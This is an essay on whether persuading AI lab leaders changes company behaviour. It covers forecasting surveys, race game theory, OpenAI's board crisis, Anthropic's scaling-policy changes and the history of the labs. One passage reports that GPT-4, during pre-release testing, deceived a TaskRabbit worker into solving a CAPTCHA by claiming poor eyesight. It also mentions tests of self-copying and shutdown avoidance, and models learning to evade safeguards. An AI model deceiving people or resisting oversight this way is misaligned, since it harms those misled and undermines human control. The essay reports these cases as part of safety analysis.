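Holden Karnofsky is an example of a prominent sceptic who changed his mind. In 2012, as co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long critique of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. He argued, among other things, that people could build AI as a tool that gives advice, as a mapping program suggests a route, and that MIRI had not taken this possibility seriously enough. By 2016 he had publicly reversed his view of the risk and made it a priority at Open Philanthropy, which he led. He also wrote the essays that FRI's sceptics had to read in 2023.

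Karnofsky took four years to change his mind. During that time Nick Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*, machine learning advanced quickly, and Karnofsky had many chances to discuss the subject with people on both sides, so his change of mind can't be credited to any single conversation. He was also in an unusually good position to be persuaded, because his job was to find the causes that most deserved money, and investigating AI risk was part of that work. A funder who discovers a neglected danger has done the job well, whereas a chief executive who reaches the same conclusion may have to tell investors that the next product will be late.

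### What new capabilities did to forecasts

Perhaps people learn faster from watching AI improve than from argument. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public where AI would stand by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance. On this scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results.

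The experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's forecasts hardly changed. Superforecasters most often chose the level of credit cards as the most likely in 2025, and the level of electricity nine months later. But of the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74 percent stayed within a point of their earlier forecast, while 15 percent raised it and 11 percent lowered it by more than a point.

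The superforecasters in this panel moved about twice as far as the experts, as one would expect if people who had underestimated AI were correcting themselves. The survey didn't test that explanation, and panellists may have responded to arguments or the general mood as well as to new models. It also asked how important AI would be, not how dangerous. Someone who decides that AI will matter as much as electricity may become more eager to build it. Of the experts surveyed, 57.5 percent expected AI's effect on the United States over 20 years to be positive.

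AI progress continued to surprise the panel during the survey. Panellists predicted the longest software task, measured in hours of human expert effort, that an AI would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress expected for the year had happened with more than seven months left.

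A panel's shift over nine months can't be compared with a sceptic's shift after 80 hours of debate, because the questions were different. These results therefore don't show that evidence changes beliefs and argument doesn't. Evidence also needs interpretation. Participants in FRI's 2023 project split almost evenly on whether an AI-driven economic boom would make catastrophe more or less likely. Some thought it would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that powerful AI had arrived. If they hadn't argued about this beforehand, both groups could have treated a boom as confirmation of their own views.

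### Chief executives are missing from the evidence

None of these studies reports results for the chief executives of frontier labs. FRI's panel includes people FRI calls industry leaders, but its June results don't separate them from the other experts. The studies therefore don't show how likely a given conversation is to change Sam Altman's or Demis Hassabis's mind.

Executives may be harder to persuade than the people in the studies because they already know the standard arguments and have money, staff and reputation invested in building AI, whereas a superforecaster who changed his estimate lost nothing. Few executives will spend 80 hours with an opponent, though a trusted adviser inside the company may get that much time with them over a year.

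In other ways, executives are easier to persuade than FRI's sceptics. The sceptics asked for real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour, and a lab's leaders can see what their own models do before anyone else. In 2026 some leaders cited such events when explaining why they wanted to slow down. Leaders are also unlikely to share the view of a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand. Those who signed the 2023 statement have at least said publicly that the danger deserves attention, so the belief that holds them back may be about a rival's intentions, the quality of their own safeguards or when they will need better ones.

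Beliefs about the next few years are much easier to test than a forecast for 2100. In FRI's tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about the next few years but disagreed about the century. An adviser could ask an executive to write down in advance which test result would make him postpone a release, and have someone outside the company run the test. They could do this even if they still disagreed about extinction.

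## Whether a persuaded leader can change what the company does

A leader can sincerely change his mind and still fail to change what the company does. Suppose an executive agrees in advance to postpone a release if a test gives a certain result. His staff must then run the test honestly and report a result that could lose them months of work. Even if they do, his rivals may carry on without him, and his directors, investors or employees may refuse to wait.

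### How a safety test becomes a target

John Wentworth, who advised campaigners to work out exactly who should make which decision, argued that large organisations act unwisely even when their members are competent, because incentives matter more and employees' wishes matter less as a company grows. People in a group of ten understand enough of each other's work to see what is valuable, but managers in a company of thousands have to reward work whose value is easy to see. His example was Google, where he thought software engineers add features that help them get promoted and neglect bugs whose harm is hard to measure.

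Trading firms partly escape this problem because their staff soon find out whether a decision made money. An AI lab can't learn about catastrophes that way. Wentworth also thought that middle managers who hide bad news tend to rise, and that people who rose under one set of rules resist changing those rules. He believed that companies with more than about 100 people almost never become saner, and that improvement usually comes when a new organisation replaces an old one.

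Wentworth expected the same thing to happen to safety tests. Once a lab's safety team releases a set of tests, the other teams win praise and perhaps promotion when their products pass and reach the public, so they start building products that pass. An engineer who sincerely worries about AI can do this too, by fixing only the behaviour the tests measure. A lab could make its tests harder to cheat, keep them secret, or reward people who hold back a model that fails. Wentworth thought each of these would help a little but none would be reliable.

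Thomas Larsen tentatively replied that people who care about promotion also care about staying alive. If everyone at a lab knows that training too large a model would kill them, each of them has a selfish reason to prevent it, and nobody has to reform the company's culture first. This argument works best when everybody immediately recognises the danger, and test results are rarely that clear. According to the update history of its safety rules (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic judged in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully replace an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. When the evidence is that uncertain, an employee who wants a successful launch can honestly conclude that the model is safe.

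The best evidence on this dispute comes from Holden Karnofsky, the former sceptic who led Open Philanthropy. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the published rules that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's models lacked certain capabilities, because the rules would otherwise have required a pause or slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements. But he says the pressure arose even though many people at the company were trying to reduce the risk, which supports Wentworth.

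Karnofsky also describes a case where a visible target helped. Anthropic wanted to stop people from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. This required filters in its products, ways to handle customers the filters wrongly blocked, and cooperation from partners who sold access to the models. Many of the people involved had other priorities. Because the published rules made the goal official, one senior employee could press every department for its share of the work. Karnofsky believes this made the filters stronger than they would otherwise have been. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try to get past its safeguards, so its staff could not easily meet the target on paper alone.

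Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gives a more mundane reason why good intentions may not lead to action. He told Wiblin in an interview that a model such as Gemini must satisfy perhaps 100 requirements at once, from speaking many languages to running fast, and that a safety change can unpredictably interfere with other requirements. The company can therefore make only a few safety changes at a time. Shah believes that companies care, but he advises outsiders to treat them as apathetic and to show exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else. A persuaded leader can prioritize a safety measure, but usually only by delaying another improvement.

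### The race as a game for two companies

A lab that reports its test results honestly still has to compete with other labs. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition that cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' situation to a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, though both would do better if both held back. This is harsher than Katja Grace's game, in which each player did best by copying the other.

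The invented numbers below illustrate how a change of belief affects such a game. They show what one company gains, and its rival faces the same choices.

| What the two companies do | Before persuasion | After persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
| The company races, the rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| The company slows down, the rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

Before its leader is persuaded, the company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, the company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If the rival races, the company gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Assurances about the rival's good intentions therefore wouldn't change the company's choice.

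Now suppose its leaders come to believe that racing endangers them too, even if they win. The value of racing alone falls to 3, and the value of both companies slowing down rises to 4. Let *p* be the probability that the rival slows down. On average, slowing down is then worth 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Slowing down is better when 4*p* is greater than 1 + 2*p*, so when *p* is greater than one half.

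Persuasion has made cooperation possible, but each company still needs a reason to expect the other to cooperate. If a campaigner persuades only one chief executive, the other still sees the original payoffs and races. The persuaded executive, if he knows this, races too. Persuading both may not be enough if neither knows that the other has been persuaded. An executive might think his rival has a 60 percent chance of having been persuaded and, if persuaded, a 70 percent chance of slowing down. This makes *p*, the chance that his rival slows down, only 42 percent, so he races.

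A slowdown is harder to achieve when more companies are involved. If it fails when even one company races ahead, and each of four rivals independently has an 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 41 percent. Each would need to be about 84 percent likely to hold back for that chance to reach 50 percent.

Verification can partly substitute for persuasion. The original payoffs change if each company has a 50 percent chance of immediately catching a rival that secretly races, and starts racing too whenever it catches one. Racing alone is now worth 2.5 on average, because half the time it turns into a race between both. Slowing down alone is worth 0.5 for the same reason. Again, slowing down pays if *p* exceeds 50 percent, although nobody has changed his mind about the danger. If the leaders are persuaded and can also catch each other half the time, the threshold falls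 to 20 percent. A campaigner who has already convinced two executives might therefore achieve more by helping them check on each other than by frightening them further.

A short pause also needs less trust, because a company that slows down alone for a few weeks loses little. If slowing down alone is worth 0.8 instead of 0 after persuasion, the threshold without verification is about 17 percent. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic's November 2026 delay lasts six weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors might react very differently to a two-year delay.

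Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma. He says that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would do that too, so his objection holds only if these companies would still rather race when everyone else offered to stop with them. If they would, better assurances that others will stop won't help, and only a government could make them slow down.

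### What OpenAI's directors could not do

A company's directors have the formal power to overrule its chief executive. OpenAI's board tried to do so in November 2023 by dismissing Sam Altman. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that the board said he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He had his job back within five days, and Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats.

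Many of the details emerged in May 2026, when the participants testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner said the decision began when Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and respected scientist, confided his concerns to her. She said there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Gold and Delouya's *There was a 'morale boost' when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (2026) reports Sutskever's testimony that he had spent months gathering evidence. Altman told the court that he was an honest and trustworthy businessman. Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) reports the verdict, but the case was about OpenAI's shift towards profit, so it doesn't settle whether the directors were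 right.

The directors' decision to dismiss Altman failed because the people who ran the company would not accept it. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, briefly replaced him. She distrusted Altman, yet she wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller explanation. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her fear that the company "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Nearly all of its roughly 770 employees threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, which had offered to hire them. The directors had the legal right to dismiss him, but doing so would have left the company with almost no staff.

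The dismissal was a poor test of whether a board can enforce a safety decision, because the directors never told employees that a particular model was too dangerous to build or release. A review by the law firm WilmerHale found that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal, according to OpenAI's March 2024 summary. Staff refused to lose a popular leader for vague reasons, but they might have accepted a delay if the board had explained clearly why it was needed.

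The testimony does bear on safety in another way, because directors can't stop a dangerous release they don't know about. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had been extremely concerned that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling directors. Murati said Altman once told her, falsely in her view, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. If she was right, even the head of technology could not rely on the company's procedures.

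Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predicted that Microsoft and OpenAI would resist a chief executive who tried to shut the company down. The events of 2023 partly support this prediction, since staff and an investor overturned a board decision that threatened the business. But Altman won because his employees were willing to leave with him, and a chief executive with that much loyalty has more room to slow the company down than a board that tries to force him to. The episode also strengthens Larsen's case for talking to ordinary employees, because employees who can reverse a board's decision by threatening to resign could use the same threat to stop a release.

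### A promise that lasted 29 months

Anthropic tried to bind its future leaders with the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. It promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if its models advanced faster than its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 on 24 February 2026.

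From the second version onwards, the old promise let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company now starts with less demanding safeguards and will add to them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept the safeguards already in place, but turned the stricter ones for future models into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

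Anthropic (2026) explained in the announcement that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". In May 2025 it had activated stronger protections because it could no longer show that its models posed little risk of helping people make biological weapons. Nine months later, after supporting a large laboratory trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. It also blamed "an anti-regulatory political climate" and requirements that were "very hard to meet unilaterally". For example, the research organisation RAND considers the security needed against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An Anthropic executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

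Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, thinks the old rules would have required Anthropic to pause too early, when it first became worried and long before it had evidence to convince anyone else. He thinks that in the political environment of early 2026 such a pause would have made the company look alarmist and helped its competitors raise money and recruit.

Oliver Habryka of LessWrong agreed that Anthropic's old policy was unworkable and that the company should abandon it, but added that "if you break promises you should be held accountable". He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In an earlier exchange, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger scolded a doubter for failing to notice how clearly the policy set out the conditions for a pause. Hubinger now says he meant only that the conditions were clear, and that Anthropic could always change them.

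Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanks the company for admitting the change in advance, but he argues that from now on "there are no commitments, only statements of intent" and that the reversal will make it harder for labs and governments to trust one another. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said that people had chosen careers because of the promise. Karnofsky replied that this was probably true to some extent, but he had seen surprisingly few specific examples.

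In the two-company game, such a promise is valuable because it raises the rival's estimate of *p*. If a persuaded rival had thought Anthropic 60 percent likely to slow down, and the new policy reduced that to 40 percent, the rival would switch from slowing down to racing. The damage would be smaller if rivals had never believed the promise. Yudkowsky says he never believed it, and Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely. Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first but came to prefer an honest statement to a commitment Anthropic would not keep. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the new reports, and that Anthropic is "grading its own homework".

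Anthropic's history also shows that a company can weaken a promise before it becomes hard to keep. In May 2025, the same month it activated the stronger protections, Anthropic changed a footnote so that the security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky says that its leaders then saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and that meeting the security requirements in that time would have required a pause, or something close to one, of perhaps several years. Anthropic rewrote the policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its commitment.

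Nine months after Anthropic dropped its written commitment, its leaders delayed a model by six weeks because they judged it necessary. The commitment had never caused a pause in 29 months. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. This delay probably doesn't meet those conditions, since it is short and investors seem to like it.

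### What a persuaded leader should promise

Shah doubts that firm commitments are wise even for a company with no competitors, because research keeps changing which actions are best. Two or three years before his December 2025 interview, many people wanted labs to train models on more writing about alignment so that the models could help more with alignment research. The prevailing opinion is now closer to the opposite, because a model may learn from such writing to imitate malicious AI characters, and a misaligned model may learn from it how to evade its developers' safeguards. A lab that had firmly committed to adding this material would now have to break that commitment or make its models more dangerous.

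Shah's example is a promise to use a particular method. A company could instead promise a result, such as keeping a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from being stolen. Karnofsky's experience suggests that this can go wrong too. Anthropic's security commitment led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, partly by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. He worries that the company neglected duller improvements that would have protected it against many more kinds of attack.

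He now prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and Anthropic has had some success with its public list of them. In February 2026 the company set a goal of building an internal system at least as good as all its paid outside testers combined at getting past its chemical and biological weapons filters. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met the goal in October, almost three months early. But Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result itself. A company that sets its own achievable goals is also unlikely to choose one that would require it to stop training.

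Promises about who makes or checks a decision avoid much of Shah's objection, because they leave the company free to change its methods. Shah would still rather see more effort go into expert oversight than into commitments. Williams and Freund suggest requiring board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level. A promise to let outsiders examine the evidence would also address Wentworth's concern, if the outsiders' careers did not depend on the launch. Such a promise would give rivals a reason to believe that a slowdown was real.

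Such outsiders are hard to find. Version 3.0 required outside review only for extremely capable models, and Karnofsky explains that Anthropic was unsure it could find suitable reviewers sooner. Many of Anthropic's employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to judge the company. In April 2026 Anthropic made its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of its directors, responsible for approving reviewers and allowed the trust to request a review itself.

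## What engagement achieved from the founding of the labs to 2025

By 2026, when Anthropic was still looking for reviewers it could trust, worried outsiders had been making requests of the labs for more than a decade. Some asked for a test, a document or a signature. Others asked a company to stop, and a few helped to start the companies. The four-part test of contact, belief, decision and survival applies to each case. Nearly all these cases are in the past, and the labs have since changed many of the people and rules involved.

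### How worry about AI helped to start three labs

Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to hasten superintelligence before he became its best-known opponent. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) describes how Yudkowsky influenced the investor's early bets on AI, inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and helped bring the company and Thiel together. In a February 2023 tweet, reproduced in Smoking Robot (2023), Sam Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded and called him "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman was needling a critic, so the tweet is weak evidence on its own, but Hagey's account supports the part about DeepMind.

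DeepMind's founders tried to keep some control over how others would use their work. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, Google agreed to set up an ethics board. As far as outsiders know, the board met only once.

Several people helped to persuade Elon Musk that AI was dangerous. He had heard the arguments of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he thought a colony on Mars might serve as a refuge. According to the 2017 essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, Hassabis then visited Musk's rocket factory and told him that AI would follow humans to Mars. Musk tried the government first. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes a biography in which Musk recalls explaining the risk to President Obama in May 2015 and suggesting regulation. "Obama got it," Musk said, but he realised that Obama would not act. Musk was also unhappy that Google's Larry Page,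 who now controlled DeepMind, did not share his concern.

That same month, Altman emailed Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In an email from November 2015, which OpenAI later published, Altman told Musk that its bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. The two announced OpenAI the next month. Seven years later, according to a former director, OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the board.

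The founders' distrust of one another mattered as much as their fear of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in an account reported by Windows Central that Musk, Altman and Ilya Sutskever feared Hassabis would use AGI to become a dictator. In 2017, when Musk wanted control of OpenAI, Sutskever and Greg Brockman told him they had the same concern about him.

Anthropic began with a similar loss of trust. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a "merge-and-assist" clause, which said that OpenAI would stop competing with a careful rival and help it if that rival came close to building AGI first. In 2019, while OpenAI was negotiating an investment from Microsoft, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first was to keep the clause, and Altman agreed. As the deal was closing, Amodei found that a new provision let Microsoft block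 any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. By Amodei's account, Altman denied that the provision existed, so Amodei read it aloud and then made a colleague confirm it to Altman directly. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

Amodei now runs a rival company, so he has reason to remember the episode unfavourably. But if his account is roughly right, it weakens the case for persuasion. He knew who would make the decision, asked for something specific, and secured an agreement, which failed within months when it conflicted with the investment. Amodei and several colleagues left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic, with early funding from people worried about AI, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

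### Did convincing Elon Musk backfire?

*OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued in 2017 that founding OpenAI was harmful. DeepMind then had a comfortable lead and had time to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A credible competitor would make it hurry, however careful both companies were, and OpenAI's habit of publishing its results would help other competitors catch up. If neither company's research led towards superintelligence, OpenAI would still do harm by drawing money and talent away from people working on the real problem. The author had talked to many people who worried about AI, and none would defend OpenAI's founding as their own opinion.

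Musk now accepts much of this. In a July 2026 interview with The Economist, he said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's power but that this had sped up the race, partly because Anthropic later split off, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI*. He had also started a second lab, xAI, in July 2023, despite years of warnings that included calling AI a greater danger than North Korea (Fortune, 2023). MyJoyOnline's *'Let's enjoy the ride' says Elon Musk, as AI fears mount* quotes him as saying that "all roads lead to acceleration", so a person can be sad about it or join in. He added that he probably wouldn't press a stop button if one existed, although he still put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to АПН's *Илон Маск рассказал "Экономисту", что наступит век всеобщего изобилия* (2026).

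Some safety researchers regret their field's role in OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. *Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024, five of whom thought the existence of these labs was probably bad. The other 12 did not necessarily disagree, since the subject didn't come up in every interview. One of the experts, Daniel Filan, compared it to a world in which people frightened of climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies. Another, Jamie Bernardi, thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT gave the public some experience of AI and made policymakers pay attention.

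Two facts weaken the charge against the people who convinced Musk. Altman's email shows he had his own reason for starting a lab, so he might have found another backer. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, so someone would probably have built powerful chatbots anyway. Defenders of the labs add that without them, companies that cared less about safety might have led the field, though nobody can show how quickly those companies would have moved.

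The narrower charge is convincing. Musk's advisers reached him and changed his mind, and he acted on his new belief and held it for more than a decade, but the result was two new competitors in a race that the advisers wanted to prevent. They had made him afraid without giving him a good plan, and he chose a bad one because he distrusted Page and Hassabis. This is less of a danger when a campaigner talks to someone who already runs a frontier lab, because that person is already in the race. It is still a danger with investors and heads of government.

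### A board seat that came with $30 million

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made the most deliberate attempt to gain influence over a lab. In March 2017 it recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join the board and, with one other director, oversee safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and argue for alignment research, serious thought about future policy problems, and high-quality basic research.

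Open Philanthropy (2017) justified the grant mainly by this partnership and much less by what the money would buy. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and the funder replied with the larger proposal. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, a lab at the frontier would probably have far more influence than any group working only on safety. OpenAI did become that important, so the funder had made a good choice of lab.

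The funder also listed the questions it would later ask, starting with whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in what OpenAI did. Nobody has publicly named a specific decision that it changed. Someone who later reviewed the correspondence and talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made the leadership spend time on safety and governance, but that it is hard to prove what difference a single director makes. Karnofsky could also be heard through Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI at the time, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as him. He was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

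Opinions on the grant differ widely. In the discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had made. Karnofsky told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he counted it among neither the better grants nor the worse ones. Critics worried that the money and the endorsement had helped OpenAI move faster. The grant was more than a fifth of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI says its nonprofit raised from donors in total, but Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was $1 billion. The endorsement may have mattered more than the money. One participant in the debate guessed that idealistic people who joined OpenAI had brought AGI forward by six months to three years. He had no data for this, and many of those people would have joined without the grant.

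Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, helped found Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, became a director that year, but Open Philanthropy no longer had a formal claim to a seat. Toner lost her seat after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in 2023.

### Twenty percent of an undefined quantity

In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find out how to control AI systems far more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Jan Leike, a longtime safety researcher, led it. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years", but dissolved it less than a year later.

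*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between, but senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. According to these sources, vice president Bob McGrew delivered the refusals, and chief technology officer Mira Murati was among those who took part in the decisions. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but The New Yorker later reported a similar shortage. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker's figure was about 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

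Nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. On the second reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team. The promise also covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If the company's total quadrupled every year, that amount would be 5 percent of the total after one year and little more than 1 percent after two.

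The team depended heavily on Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments over computing power. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortages got worse after November 2023, when he voted to dismiss Altman and never returned to work. One source disagreed, saying the shortages had been there from the start. The quarrel over Altman explains much of the failure if most of the sources are right. But if the shortages were there from the start, even a co-founder could not get the company to keep its public promise.

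Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and Brockman thanked him and said OpenAI needed to keep improving its safety work. Goldman (2024) reported that Leike addressed his last message to OpenAI's employees and urged them to change the culture themselves.

### Outside testers and GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a team led by Beth Barnes at Christiano's Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team tested whether the model could gain money and computing power, copy itself and avoid shutdown, and found that it couldn't do so effectively. In one exercise, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA after claiming that it had poor eyesight.

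OpenAI published these results in the model's system card, a report on its risks. It also acknowledged that ARC Evals had not tested the final version and could not fine-tune the model (train it further to draw out hidden abilities). Because the results were reassuring, nobody learned whether bad ones would have delayed the release.

OpenAI had also hired forecasters to estimate how the launch might speed up the race between labs. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching with less publicity would reduce the acceleration. OpenAI also published that advice in the system card, but although it had allowed an outside test, it released the model without waiting the extra six months.

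Christiano's years at OpenAI probably helped ARC Evals get access to GPT-4, and the company also had commercial reasons to avoid surprises. METR and Apollo Research tested several later OpenAI models before release. But in April 2025 testers told the Financial Times that they sometimes had only days to assess a new model, when they had once had several months.

### How safety policies spread, and what auditors found

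In 2023 the same small team, ARC Evals, proposed that labs publish rules linking dangerous capabilities to safeguards. This became the most widely copied practice in the industry. Anthropic published the first such policy that September and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach and inspiring the policy. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

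These policies are the clearest case of outside influence before 2025. They have the structure that ARC Evals proposed, and the first company to adopt it credited ARC Evals. Governments helped spread the idea. Britain asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, and four more joined later. The companies also agreed that, as a last resort, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below the limits they had set.

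By early 2025, METR counted 12 companies with a published framework, out of the 20 that had signed the Seoul commitments. xAI had only a draft when the deadline passed. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, later scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and gave them between 8 and 35 percent. Its criteria were stricter than the Seoul commitments, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promises.

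Outsiders also checked whether companies kept their safety commitments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments included transparency but set no deadline for it, so each side had grounds for its position.

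The companies have kept their safety policies but weakened the provisions that might stop them. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself the option of relaxing its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026.

### Published plans and a signed sentence

In December 2022, Rob Bensinger of MIRI and Yudkowsky publicly challenged the labs to publish their plans for alignment. They praised OpenAI for having done so that summer, although they thought its plan was bad, and asked readers to write their own criticisms of it. In early March 2023, members of DeepMind's alignment team posted an outline of their strategy, and Anthropic published a long essay on its views about safety. The challenge may have prompted these publications, but so may the release of ChatGPT, which came in the same week as the challenge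 and suddenly gave every lab a large audience that wanted to know what it was doing.

In February 2023 OpenAI published a broader statement, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a rare case where a draft can be compared with the final text. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sent a draft to Nate Soares. Soares objected to the aim of sharing "access to" AGI widely, which he compared to putting a nuclear bomb in every household. He also disliked the phrase "amplifier of humanity" and a line that said the future would not be an "unqualified utopia". OpenAI thanked him among its reviewers but kept all three, though he may have had more effect on other passages.

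The Center for AI Safety asked for less in its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed in May 2023. Altman had written in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, so his signature made an old belief more visible. Campaigners could now quote the companies' own leaders to politicians, but the statement didn't commit the signatories to any action.

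Altman made a more specific proposal the same month, when he told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. But two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

### Requests to stop

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asking governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Musk, who had registered the company that became xAI about two weeks before the letter appeared. No lab announced a pause, and no government ordered one. In May, Google said it was training Gemini, its next large model.

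Altman said that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the signatories wanted for its own reasons, so its decision isn't evidence that the letter worked. The letter did get newspapers and parliaments to discuss a slowdown, which may have helped later campaigns.

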